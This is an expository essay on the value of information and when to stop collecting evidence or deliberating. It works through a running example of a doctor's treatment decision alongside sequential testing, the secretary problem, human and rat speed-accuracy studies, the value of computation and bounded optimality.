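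These thresholds are calculated as if a test's accuracy were fixed. But many tests produce a number, such as the level of a substance in the blood, and a doctor can choose how high it must be to count as positive. The best cutoff depends on how likely the illness was before the test. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that ignoring this makes doctors test too little. For the infected patient, a better cutoff might make a test worth a two-hour wait when the usual cutoff would not.

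### When the theorem fails

The theorem applies only to free information, and most information is not free. As above, Pettigrew subtracts the cost from the information's value and compares the result with the best alternative use of the time, even something as minor as making a sandwich.

It also requires the same options to be available afterwards. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, and Costello says he is, because he has already lit it to check. His test used up the match. The doctor's wait makes an option worse without removing it, since the drug she can give after two hours is worth 10 points less to an infected patient than the drug she can give now.

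The harder exceptions involve information that costs nothing and leaves every option open. Someone may still have reason to refuse it if she weighs risks differently than expected utility theory prescribes, if her probabilities are imprecise, or if she doubts she will respond to the evidence correctly.

### A cautious doctor who refuses a free test

Lara Buchak argued in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that it is sometimes rational to avoid evidence because the risk of being misled outweighs the likely gain. Her theory of choice lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow explain the theory and why many people find it attractive in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019).

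In one example, a lottery has 100 tickets and a person faces two choices. The first is between $1,000 for certain and a gamble in which one ticket pays nothing, ten pay $2,000 and the other 89 pay $1,000. The second is between eleven tickets that pay $1,000 and ten that pay $2,000, with all other tickets paying nothing. Many people take the certain $1,000 in the first choice and the ten $2,000 tickets in the second. No way of assigning utilities to the amounts of money can make both picks maximize expected utility, because the two choices differ only in what the same 89 tickets pay, which is $1,000 in the first and nothing in the second, whichever option you take. Yet it seems reasonable to want the sure thing when there is one.

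Buchak values a gamble by starting with the value of its worst outcome and adding the gain from each step up to the next better outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If the weight equals the chance, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, and Campbell-Moore and Salow mostly use the square of the chance.

Suppose the doctor is cautious in this way, and someone offers her the imperfect test free, with an instant result. If she treats now, she scores 90 for certain. If she tests, her worst score is 60, which she gets if the patient is infected and the test misses it. She has a 0.96 chance of scoring at least 90, which is 30 points above the worst score, and a 0.48 chance of scoring 100, which is 10 points above that.

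| | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of testing | 60 + 0.96 × 30 + 0.48 × 10 | 93.6 |
| Cautious value of testing | 60 + 0.96² × 30 + 0.48² × 10 | 89.95 |
| Treating now, on either method | 90 for certain | 90 |

The cautious doctor should turn down the test. This is strange because she would be at least as satisfied after either result as she is now. If the result is positive, she gives the drug and scores 90, the same as if she had not tested. If it is negative, the chance that the patient is healthy is 12/13, and withholding the drug is worth 60 + (12/13)² × 40, or about 94.1, by her own method.

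This breaks a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If you would prefer an option after learning that something is true, and also after learning that it is false, you should prefer it before you find out. Expected utility theory satisfies the rule, and Pettigrew uses the rule to give another proof of the theorem. Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that any theory that allows violations of the rule sometimes implies that people should avoid free information.

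The doctor can't count on ignoring the test result, because she knows in advance that a negative result will make her think it better to withhold the drug. By her present standards, testing and then withholding the drug after a negative result is slightly worse than treating everyone. If she could bind herself to give the drug whatever the result, looking at it would neither harm nor help her.

Some theorists think the refusal of free evidence is a good reason to reject theories like Buchak's. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave that open, but they argue that defenders of these theories cannot say that avoiding evidence is irrational only as a way of forming beliefs. If this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be reasonable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

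The exception is narrow in the doctor's case. If the test detected 91% of infections instead of 90%, the cautious value of testing would be 90.18 and she would test. Her refusal also depends on judging one patient at a time. If she were choosing a policy for hundreds of similar patients and cared about their average score, that average would almost certainly be close to 93.6 with testing, and even a cautious doctor would test.

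### Imprecise probabilities and unreliable updating

Sometimes a person's evidence does not support a single probability. Pettigrew describes an urn, due to Daniel Ellsberg, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet that a ball drawn at random will be yellow or black has exactly a 2/3 chance of winning, while a bet that it will be yellow or red has a chance anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Someone who compares the bets by their worst cases chooses yellow or black.

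Now someone offers to tell her, for free, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, her bet wins only if the ball is black, and for all she knows there are no black balls, so she will switch to the other bet, which now wins if the ball is red. Accepting the offer is therefore equivalent to betting on yellow or red from the start. That guarantees her only a 1/3 chance of winning, so by her own standard she should refuse the offer.

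*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) examines the conflict between imprecise beliefs and the idea that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), free information cannot have negative value for someone who judges by the worst case if she can commit to ignoring it. It can have negative value only when she has to act on what she learns, or knows that she will.

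A person with precise probabilities who maximizes expected utility can have reason to refuse free information. The proof that she should always accept it assumes she is certain she will update by conditionalization. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that a rational person should not be certain of this, since she might, for example, have a stroke. Her doubts can lower the expected value of learning even if she does update correctly.

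Suppose the doctor fears that she will read the result of the free test backwards. Then she would withhold the drug after a positive result and give it after a negative one, which by the earlier table scores 33.6 + 46.8 = 80.4. If q is the probability of this mistake, her expected score from testing is 93.6 − 13.2q. If q is more than about 0.27, this is below the 90 she expects from treating the patient without looking at the result, so she should not look. Neth concludes that expected utility theory can itself require refusing free information, so such refusals are no objection to the theory.

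Even a careful reasoner can go wrong if the way she gets her evidence is biased. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If you ask its owner about the colour, he will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Both answers are true, but conditionalizing on either raises your credence in teal from 1/3 to 1/2. You would then accept a bet that pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, since its expected value is 0.5 by your new credences. By your original credences it is −1/3, so you would do better not to ask.

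Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that such cases challenge the principle that it is always rational to gather free evidence. In this case, you can avoid the problem if you know how the owner chooses his answer, by updating on the fact that he gave it. Hearing "rose or teal" then leaves rose and teal equally likely, while hearing "teal or ochre" makes ochre certain. You accept the bet only after hearing "rose or teal", and asking is worth 1/3 on average. Philosophers disagree about whether people can always update this way, since it requires them to know exactly what evidence they have received.

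## When should you stop collecting evidence?

The doctor with the possibly infected patient could run her test only once. But evidence often comes in pieces, and after each piece you can either act or wait for more. A drug trial adds patients week by week, and an employer meets job applicants one after another. In such cases, the best time to stop depends on what the evidence has shown so far, so you can't fix it in advance.

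### Wald's sequential test

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald published a procedure for choosing between two hypotheses. After each observation, you calculate how many times more probable your observations so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. You stop when this ratio rises above one preset limit or falls below another. George Barnard developed the same idea independently during the Second World War.

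Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. A head is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as probable if the coin favours heads, so each head multiplies the odds that it does by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Eight heads in a row and 44 heads in 80 tosses both give a lead of 8, and odds of 1.5⁸, or about 25.6 to 1.

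If you stop at a lead of 8 in either direction, your chance of being wrong is 1 / 26.6, or about 3.8%. A coin that favours heads adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the lead per toss on average. The lead ends at +8 in 96.2% of cases and at −8 in the rest, so its average final value is 7.4, and the test takes an average of 7.4 / 0.2 = 37 tosses. A test with a fixed number of tosses would need about 75 to be as accurate. The sequential test saves tosses by stopping early when the results are lopsided, but it takes more than 75 in about 8% of cases.

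In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes that one of the two hypotheses is exactly right. If the coin is fair, the test runs for 64 tosses on average and then classifies it as biased, with the same apparent 3.8% chance of error. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling*, the method's uses include detecting excess deaths caused by lax hospital procedures or a murderous doctor.

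### How high to set the limit

A higher limit means fewer mistakes but more tosses. The best limit is the one with the lowest total when you multiply the chance of a mistake by the number of tosses you would make to avoid one, then add the average number of tosses.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Best lead to stop at | Chance of error | Average tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 tosses | 0 (guess at once) | 50% | 0 |
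| 100 tosses | 4 | 16.5% | 13 |
| 400 tosses | 8 | 3.8% | 37 |
| 1,600 tosses | 12 | 0.8% | 59 |

Making each toss four times as burdensome has the same effect as making mistakes a quarter as bad. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the two limits are no longer symmetrical, but they still lie on either side of the action threshold. The doctor's threshold is a probability of 0.25, so she should stop testing when the probability of infection is far enough above or below 0.25, rather than one half.

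As with the doctor's single test, more evidence is worth collecting only if it could change your choice. It is easy to misapply this rule by looking only one toss ahead. At a lead of 4, the next toss cannot change your answer, because it will leave the lead at 3 or 5. But if a mistake is as bad as having to make 400 tosses, it is worth carrying on, because several more tosses might change your answer.

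The doctor would face the same problem if she could repeat her test. A positive result raises the probability of infection to 0.75. If a second test came back negative, the probability would fall to about 0.27, and she would still give the drug, so one more test is worth nothing. Two negative results would bring the probability below 0.05. Testing again, and then a third time if the second result is negative, would be worth about 1.4 points if the results were instant. It is worthwhile only if each test takes less than about 20 minutes, because most patients with a positive first result are infected and lose 5 points an hour while they wait.

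That calculation assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. Pettigrew gives the example of pulling the handle of a locked door a second time. The door will almost certainly do what it did before, so the second pull adds very little evidence, though it might still be worth the effort if a lot depends on the door being locked.

### Why a deadline lowers the limit

With unlimited tosses, a lead of 6 leaves you in the same position after 10 tosses as after 100, so the best limit never changes. With a deadline, it depends on how many tosses are left. If you have a lead of 5 and only five tosses left, they can at worst produce a tie, so there is no point in making them. The best limit can therefore never be higher than the number of tosses left, even if you would have held out for a lead of 8 earlier.

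Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved a more general result that also covers many cases where you don't know exactly when time will run out. They assigned a penalty to each moment of delay, to a wrong answer and to missing the deadline. The upper and lower limits then move towards each other over time until they meet, when you should answer whatever the evidence. In their simulations with coins that land heads 45% or 55% of the time, the gap between the limits for a fixed deadline narrowed smoothly to zero.

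Their proof requires the penalty for missing the deadline to be at least half the penalty for a wrong answer. A guess between two hypotheses is wrong half the time, so if the penalty for missing the deadline were smaller, a person in doubt might prefer to let the time run out, and the limits could widen.

How strongly the evidence must favor one option before you choose it should also fall over time when you don't know how strong the evidence is. If you have read fifty reviews of two restaurants and still can't tell which is better, they are probably about equally good, and you will lose little by choosing the worse one.

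### Choosing among candidates you see only once

Suppose a known number of candidates arrive in random order, and you must accept or reject each one on the spot. You can rank the ones you have seen, but you don't know how good candidates usually are, and you succeed only if you pick the best one. Mathematicians call this the secretary problem. The best plan is to reject about the first 37% and then accept the next one who is better than everyone before.

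Suppose there are n candidates and you automatically reject the first r. The best candidate is in any given position i with probability 1/n. If i is later than r, you will still be looking when you reach that position only if the best of the previous i − 1 candidates was among the first r, which has probability r / (i − 1). Adding up all the positions after r gives your chance of success:

(r/n) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)) ≈ x ln(1/x), where x = r/n.

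The chance of getting the best candidate is highest, at about 37%, when you reject the first 1/e of the candidates, which is also about 37%. With ten candidates, the best choice is to reject the first three, and you will then get the best one about 40% of the time. The rule often fails because the best candidate was among those you rejected at the start, and you then end up with the last one.

The rule depends on all of those assumptions. If you can go back to earlier candidates and you lose nothing by looking further, you should see them all. If you already know how candidates' scores are spread, you don't need to reject anyone just to learn what a good score is. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and you want the highest score you can get on average. With one candidate to come, you should accept anyone who scores above 50, because the last one will score 50 on average. With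 two to come the bar is 62.5, and with three it is about 69.5. As with the coin and the deadline, the bar falls as the chances run out.

If the supply of candidates is unlimited but you lose 2 points for each one you see, you should accept the first who scores above 80. When a candidate scores exactly 80, the next has a 20% chance of being better, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain from looking again equals the 2 points you would lose. This is Simon's satisficing, with the acceptable level set by calculation.

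### Do people and animals set good limits?

Psychologists study this question with long series of quick decisions in which people earn money for each correct answer and can answer whenever they like. They usually measure success by the reward rate, which is the proportion of correct answers divided by the average time per question, including pauses. The usual theory is the drift diffusion model, a continuous version of Wald's test in which evidence builds up until it reaches a limit. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, shows that a single limit always maximizes the reward rate. It is best to answer almost immediately if the question is very easy, or so hard that thinking won't help. It is best to deliberate longest on questions of medium difficulty, where the best performer gets about 18% wrong.

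Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested this in two experiments at Princeton. In one, 20 people judged whether a cloud of dots, in which only 11% of the dots moved together, was drifting left or right. In the other, 60 people judged whether more or less than half of a grid was filled with asterisks. Participants earned 1 cent per correct answer, and the top earner in each group of 20 won $100. The pause between questions varied from half a second to two seconds, and in some blocks a mistake added a delay.

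When the pauses were longer, people took more time over each answer and made fewer mistakes, as the theory predicts. But on average they set their limits too high and answered too slowly. Only the 30% who earned the most came close to the best possible decision times. This is partly to be expected, because people who set the best limits are bound to earn a lot, but it still shows that a sizeable minority found them.

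Bogacz and colleagues suggest that people may care about being right for its own sake. They also point out that the reward rate falls more steeply below the best limit than above it, so someone unsure of the best limit should err on the high side. The same is true of the coin. If a mistake counts as 400 extra tosses, the combined total averages 52 tosses at the best lead of 8, 62 at a lead of 12 and 79 at a lead of 4.

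Practice removes most of the excess caution. Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, gave 17 adults 13 to 15 daily sessions of the dots task, at 2 cents per correct answer, with five levels of difficulty. People were too slow at first, but after about six sessions they earned about 98% of the maximum on the three easier levels. They earned about 90% on the second hardest level and 78% on the hardest, where the dots moved entirely at random and the best policy was to guess immediately. Nobody had told them that some blocks contained no information, so they may have kept looking for a pattern. The high scores are partly due to the reward curve being nearly flat around its peak, so a limit slightly off the best one reduces earnings very little.

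In these experiments, the researchers had to infer people's limits from their answers and response times. Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, made the evidence visible instead. Three groups of 60 people watched a pigeon wander on a screen towards one of two piles of seeds and said which pile it was heading for. The pigeon's position when they decided showed their limit directly.

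When the penalty for a wrong answer rose from zero to four coins, people raised their limits, as they should. When the penalty was lost time instead, the limit had little effect on earnings, and people barely changed it. They also used a higher limit in blocks where the pigeon's movements were less informative. But when the quality of the evidence changed unpredictably from one decision to the next, they used the same limit throughout, although adjusting it would have earned them more. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* also reports that people used the same limit at every level of difficulty, but most of the questions in that study were hard, so working out the difficulty first would not have been worth the time.

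How well people judge when to stop varies a good deal with the design of the task. *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* (Taylor, Brown and Evans, 2025) describes earlier studies in which people were too cautious by default and others in which long pauses after mistakes made their usual caution about right. Many researchers had assumed that people do better when each block of questions lasts a fixed time, because slow answers then visibly cost money. Taylor, Brown and Evans found that people did at least as well in blocks with a fixed number of questions.

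Rats also trade speed for accuracy. In *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, 32 rats watched lights flash on the left and right. Each flash had a 75% chance of being on the side with the reward, so it multiplied the odds in favor of the side it appeared on by 3. Most rats were more accurate when they waited longer. This doesn't show whether they waited the right length of time, but *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* compared 26 rats with the same theoretical best used for humans, and reports that they solved the trade-off after training.

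### Acting on 70% of the information

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote in his 2016 letter to shareholders that you should probably make most decisions with about 70% of the information you wish you had, and that waiting for 90% usually means being too slow. We can use the coin to test two readings of this advice.

The first rule is to collect 70% of the evidence and then decide. Someone who wants 75 coin tosses would stop after 53 and be wrong about 7% of the time. Someone who instead stops once heads or tails leads by 7 is wrong only 5.5% of the time and needs just 31 tosses on average. The 70% rule does worse on both counts because it doesn't take the results into account. Someone following it would keep tossing after ten heads in a row, and would stop after 53 tosses even with 27 heads and 26 tails.

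How sure you should be before acting depends on the decision, so the second reading, that you should act once you are 70% sure, is wrong as a general rule. A lead of 2 makes you 69% sure, and stopping there is best only if a mistake is as bad as making about 31 to 54 tosses. The doctor should give the drug when she is only 40% sure of an infection, but Jill would have to be more than 99.9% sure that drug B was the cure before giving it.

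The share of the information you have already collected can also become irrelevant partway through an investigation. Pettigrew imagines a detective who is watching 24 hours of security footage because she thinks DNA testing is too expensive. If she then learns that it is cheap, she should switch to the DNA test, however much of the footage she has watched.

Bezos was right that later evidence is usually worth less than earlier evidence. The first 53 tosses cut the chance of error from 50% to 7%, and the next 22 cut it only to about 4%. He also wrote that being wrong may do less harm than you think if you are good at correcting course, which is a sound reason for a company to set a low limit for decisions it can reverse and a higher one for those it can't.

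## When should you stop thinking?

Waiting for a test result and working through a calculation both take time, but the calculation only shows you what follows from the facts you already have. Leonard Savage saw in 1967 that this causes trouble for expected utility theory. Suppose you have to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit is a mathematical fact, so a coherent person has credence 1 in the right answer. To comply with the theory, you would have to calculate the digit, even if the prize weren't worth the work.

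Suppose you win $10 for naming the digit correctly. A guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth $1, while a finished calculation is worth $10. Calculating is therefore worthwhile only if the effort costs you less than $9. The standard theory cannot produce this result, for the same reason that it wrongly implies John Watson should ignore Moriarty's note. Savage wondered whether adding the cost of thinking to the theory would lead to paradox, as he was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

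The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply that I. J. Good made in 1983, in which an accomplice knows a digit of π but tells you too little to work it out. You can coherently be unsure what the accomplice knows and give each possible digit a credence of 1/10. But this replaces a question about π with a question about a person, and it leaves open how long you should spend calculating.

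### What a calculation is worth

The value of computation is how much further thinking is expected to improve a choice, minus the loss from the time it takes. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson adapted it from the theory of the value of information and Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applied it to a medical program that had to decide how long to reason before acting.

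Until now the doctor's 0.4 has been the probability of infection that her evidence supports. Suppose instead that 0.4 is her first impression from a chart she hasn't finished working through. The chart contains everything she needs to calculate the probability, and she thinks the calculation is equally likely to give 0.1 or 0.7, which average 0.4.

If the answer is 0.7, she will give the drug and score 90. If it is 0.1, she will withhold it and expect 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 100 = 96. Her average is 93, which is 3 points more than she gets by giving the drug now. The chance that she gives the drug late to an infected patient is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so delay lowers her average by 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 points an hour. A half-hour calculation gains her 3 − 0.875, or about 2.1 points. She should do the calculation if it takes less than about 1 hour and 43 minutes.

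The arithmetic is the same as for a medical test, but a perfect reasoner would still want the test and have no use for the calculation. She would have known its answer as soon as she read the chart.

The best thing to think about can depend on options you already understand completely. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out the true worth of either reduces your total by 0.2. If you also have a fallback worth 0, examining A first gives the higher expected total, 1.05 instead of 1.01. If the fallback is worth 1, examining B first is better, with 1.20 instead of 1.14. Examining B has become more useful because you would now abandon it for the fallback if it turned out to be worth only 0.25.

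### Steps that are useful only together

Suppose the doctor's chart contains two sets of blood results, and she needs 12 minutes to interpret each. Each is equally likely to be reassuring or worrying. There is a 1 in 4 chance that both are reassuring, in which case the probability of infection is 0.1. Otherwise it is 0.5. The average is still 0.4.

She considers interpreting one set. If it is reassuring, the probability falls to 0.3, and if it is worrying, the probability rises to 0.5. Both are above her action threshold of 0.25, so she would give the drug either way. Judged on its own, interpreting this set gains nothing and loses 0.4 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.4 points through delay. The same is true of the other set.

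But she could plan to interpret one set, give the drug if that set is worrying, and interpret the other if it is reassuring. She then has a 1 in 4 chance of learning that the probability is 0.1, which raises her score from 90 to 96, so the plan gains 1.5 points on average. The delay takes away 0.5 points, so the net gain is 1 point. As with the coin tosses, someone who looked only one step ahead would wrongly stop.

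Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this one-step rule leads you to keep thinking, the best possible policy would too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early.

So the value of a first step depends on whether you will have time for the next. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) gives the example of a chess player short of time who ignores a complicated move because she could not think through its consequences. The doctor should likewise skip the first set of results if she knows she will be called away in 12 minutes.

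Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. Perfect information about the infection is worth 6 points to the doctor, so if each step cost her a fixed 0.4 points, the best policy would take at most 15 steps on average. In a single case, though, the findings may keep cancelling one another out, as heads and tails can, and the best policy may then continue for any number of steps.

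In practice, rough versions of the calculation can still do well. Russell and Wefald conceded in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that judging one step at a time is untenable in general. Yet their Othello program, which used this method, soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. In *Learning to Select Computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) use the fact that the true gain from a computation lies between its one-step gain and the value of perfect information. For the doctor's first set of results, those limits are 0 and 6, and the true gain is 1.5 before subtracting the delay. Their program learns from experience how to choose computations on this basis, and it came close to the best possible performance on three kinds of problem.

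### Procedures you can interrupt

A person who doesn't know when time will run out needs a way of thinking that yields a usable answer at any moment. Computer scientists call such procedures "anytime" or "flexible" algorithms. A chess program, for example, first looks one move ahead and records the best move, then looks two moves ahead and revises its choice if necessary, then three, and so on. When the clock runs out, it plays its latest choice.

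Searching one move deeper at a time repeats earlier work, but it adds little computation. With 30 legal moves in every position, looking four moves ahead means examining 810,000 final positions, and looking one, two and three moves ahead first adds only 27,930, or about 3%.

If you need a remote digit of π and work through the digits in order, stopping just before it leaves you no better off than when you started. The doctor, by contrast, can easily be interrupted if she first settles on a provisional choice. At 0.4 she should give the drug, so she can do that if she has to decide before she finishes working through the chart.

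Some procedures need a time limit set in advance, such as a plan for spending exactly eight minutes on a problem. You can make one interruptible by running it for one minute, then starting again with two minutes, then four, then eight. If someone interrupts you after 14 minutes, you have the result of the four-minute run. Once the first run is over, your latest answer always comes from a run at least a quarter as long as the time you have spent.

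### From single decisions to whole programs

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) distinguished four standards for an agent that has to spend time computing and asked which one a designer should use.

| Standard | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | At every instant, doing whatever has the highest expected utility given the information so far | Computing takes time, so no agent can do this except in trivial cases |
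| Calculative rationality | Eventually reaching the choice that was best when the thinking began | The answer can come far too late |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, finding the best combination of thinking and acting | Choosing what to think about takes time too, and is often harder than the original problem |
| Bounded optimality | Running the program that performs best on the agent's machine in its environment | The best program depends on which situations the agent will meet |

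A calculatively rational chess program would find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality corresponds to Good's "type II" rationality, which is maximizing expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian found a problem with applying this standard to one decision at a time, although it seems to answer Savage.

A chess program with a time limit for each move should ideally examine whichever positions will lead it to pick the best move, but it usually takes a full analysis to find out which positions those are. The difficulty is even plainer in Savage's bet. The best possible use of your time there is to write down the right digit immediately, so by that standard any calculation wastes time.

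Russell and Subramanian's solution is to judge the program that produces the decisions. Suppose the digit is 7. A program that always answers "7" does perfectly on this one bet. Over many bets on different digits, it is right about a tenth of the time, and a program that calculates the digit when the prize is large enough and guesses otherwise will beat it. Russell and Subramanian note that metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide if the designer is building an agent for a single decision in a single situation. The two differ only when the agent has to deal with many situations that nobody can list in advance.

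They add that a designer controls only the program, which produces the agent's acts and computations. A standard for separate acts can therefore demand a set of choices that no program could produce. They compare the change to the move in moral philosophy from judging single acts by their consequences to judging general rules by theirs, although philosophers did so for other reasons. They also cite Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department choosing doctoral students. Dennett concluded that the best admissions procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating.

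Bounded optimality is a practical standard in the sense used here, since some program can always meet it. Russell and Subramanian constructed provably best programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. For harder problems they proposed a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a computer some fixed number of times faster, it would do as well as the best program does on the original computer.

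One drawback of this standard is that an agent can be bounded-optimal and still make a particular choice that is plainly bad. Another is that someone has to find the program. That may be a huge task, but the designer can do it before the agent is under any time pressure, much as a hospital can work out a treatment rule long before a patient arrives.

### Deciding how long to think

Whether to think for another half hour is itself a decision, and making it well takes thought. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with saving for retirement. Your first problem is how much to save. Working that out takes effort, so your second problem is how to decide. You could choose a method straight away or first think about which method to choose, and choosing between these options is a third problem. Each new level improves on the previous one for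 the same reason that the second improved on the first, so there seems to be no natural place to stop.

This threatens theories of bounded rationality in two ways. If the list of problems never ends, your situation may have no complete description, and so there may be no fact about what is rational for you to do. And the longer the list, the less it resembles anything a person with limited time could face.

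According to Thorstad, the economist Barton Lipman answered the first worry in 1991. Lipman proved that if you keep adding levels, usually uncountably many, you reach a problem that already contains every way of acting and every way of deliberating. Adding another level then changes nothing. A rational agent takes the best option in that final problem, which may be to use a simple method and stop deliberating. So the regress need not make the idea of a best choice meaningless. The result doesn't resolve the second worry, because nobody with limited time could formulate Lipman's final problem.

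The social theorist Jon Elster proposed the blunter solution that at some point people have to stop and act on a judgment they have not justified by calculation. This is hard to dispute as a description of what people do, but it does not distinguish someone who stops at a sensible point from someone who stops at an arbitrary one.

Interpreting the two sets of blood results in the best way gains the doctor 1 point over giving the drug immediately. She loses about 2 points for each hour she spends wondering whether to interpret them, so half an hour of wondering would use up the whole gain. Thorstad observes that the effort of solving these problems rises quickly from one level to the next, while the benefit soon shrinks. A person with a rough idea of what is at stake therefore has a good reason to stop after one or two levels, even if she can't prove that she chose the best moment.

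Thorstad treats how to deliberate and what to choose as separate problems, each with its own standard. The doctor can therefore choose the right treatment after deliberating for too long, or deliberate sensibly and still choose the wrong one.

### Why no time limit is certain to work

A simple way to end the regress is to set a time limit, such as ten minutes, and make the decision when time runs out. Leslie Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that for some decisions, no such limit is guaranteed to work.

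The name comes from a story linked to the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, in which a donkey exactly halfway between two bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport put the argument mathematically. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and a donkey that starts at either bale stays there and eats. Suppose also that the donkey's position after a day depends continuously on where it started, so a tiny change in the starting point never causes a sudden jump in the result. As the starting point moves from 0 to 1, the position after a day must then pass through every point between them. Some starting points therefore leave the donkey between the bales after a day, and the same is true after a week, or however long it takes to starve.

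Nobody can be certain of choosing between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on something that varies continuously. Lamport's modern example is a driver at an unguarded railway crossing who must either cross or wait. The driver crosses if the train is far away and waits if it is already there. For some arrival times in between, the driver starts, hesitates and is still on the track when the train comes.

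The usual suggestion, that the driver should wait whenever he can't decide, doesn't help, because he then has to decide whether he can decide, and the same argument applies to that decision. Random disturbances don't help either, because they are as likely to make a decided driver hesitate as to make a hesitating driver decide.

Removing one of the conditions does help. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can brake and then take as long as he likes to choose left or right. Someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each. Extra time also makes failure much less likely without ruling it out. The problem arises in computers whenever an outside device sends a signal at an unpredictable moment, and engineers deal with it by giving the circuit a little longer to settle. If the chance of still being undecided halved every second, it would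 be about one in a million after 20 seconds.

The argument depends on continuity. Lamport defends this as an assumption physicists generally require of a theory, but he doesn't claim a general proof. He did not know whether indecision of this kind has ever caused a real accident, because investigators have never looked for it. For most decisions the danger is negligible. People hesitate when the options are nearly equal, like the two restaurants with similar reviews, so a quick choice risks little. If the doctor's credence is 0.26, just above her threshold, withholding the drug loses only 0.4 points, while hesitating for an hour and then giving it loses 1.3.

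### How people spend their thinking time

Strong chess players think longest over close choices. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) analyses online games between skilled players with one to ten minutes a side. Their average thinking time was longest when the best move was about a tenth of a pawn better than the alternative. That doesn't prove they were wasting time, because a player can't see in advance that two moves are nearly equal, and some of the other moves may be blunders.

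A better test is whether people think longer when thinking would help. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to pick the best move with a very shallow search and again with a deep one. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in the player's chance of winning between the two moves, which was zero if both searches picked the same move.

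Players took longer when the benefit of thinking was larger, under all 11 time limits studied. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when thinking could raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it could not raise it. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players adjusted their time more, although the effect of skill was modest.

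Players don't know what deeper thought will reveal, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player could expect, given how uncertain the first evaluation of each move was. This expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players spent longer on positions where it looked as though more thought might reveal a better move, even when their first idea turned out to be the best.

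The evidence on the cost of time is more mixed. Russek and colleagues measured that cost by how much players' chances of winning fell as their clocks ran down, and calculated how long it was worth thinking in each situation. Players' thinking times followed the same general pattern as the calculated ones. But the calculation had players speeding up steadily as time ran out, whereas real players were slowest in the middle of the game, perhaps because they had memorized their opening moves. The study also doesn't show how players choose how long to think, and they may follow rules of thumb that happen to give similar results.

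Researchers can tell from chess games how long people think, but not what they think about. To study what people think about, Frederick Callaway and colleagues had them plan routes through a web of points on a screen, in experiments reviewed in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025). In the basic version, each point held a gain or loss of 5 or 10, which stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and each click meant a three-second wait. Each click represented a step of thought, and participants could stop clicking and choose a route whenever they liked.

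In the first experiment, participants earned on average 0.92 points less per round than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. A model that looked only one click ahead predicted their behaviour much worse than one that took later clicks into account, so people seem to avoid the mistake of judging each click alone. They also adapted to the problem, tending to look at the ends of the routes first when all the large gains and losses were there.

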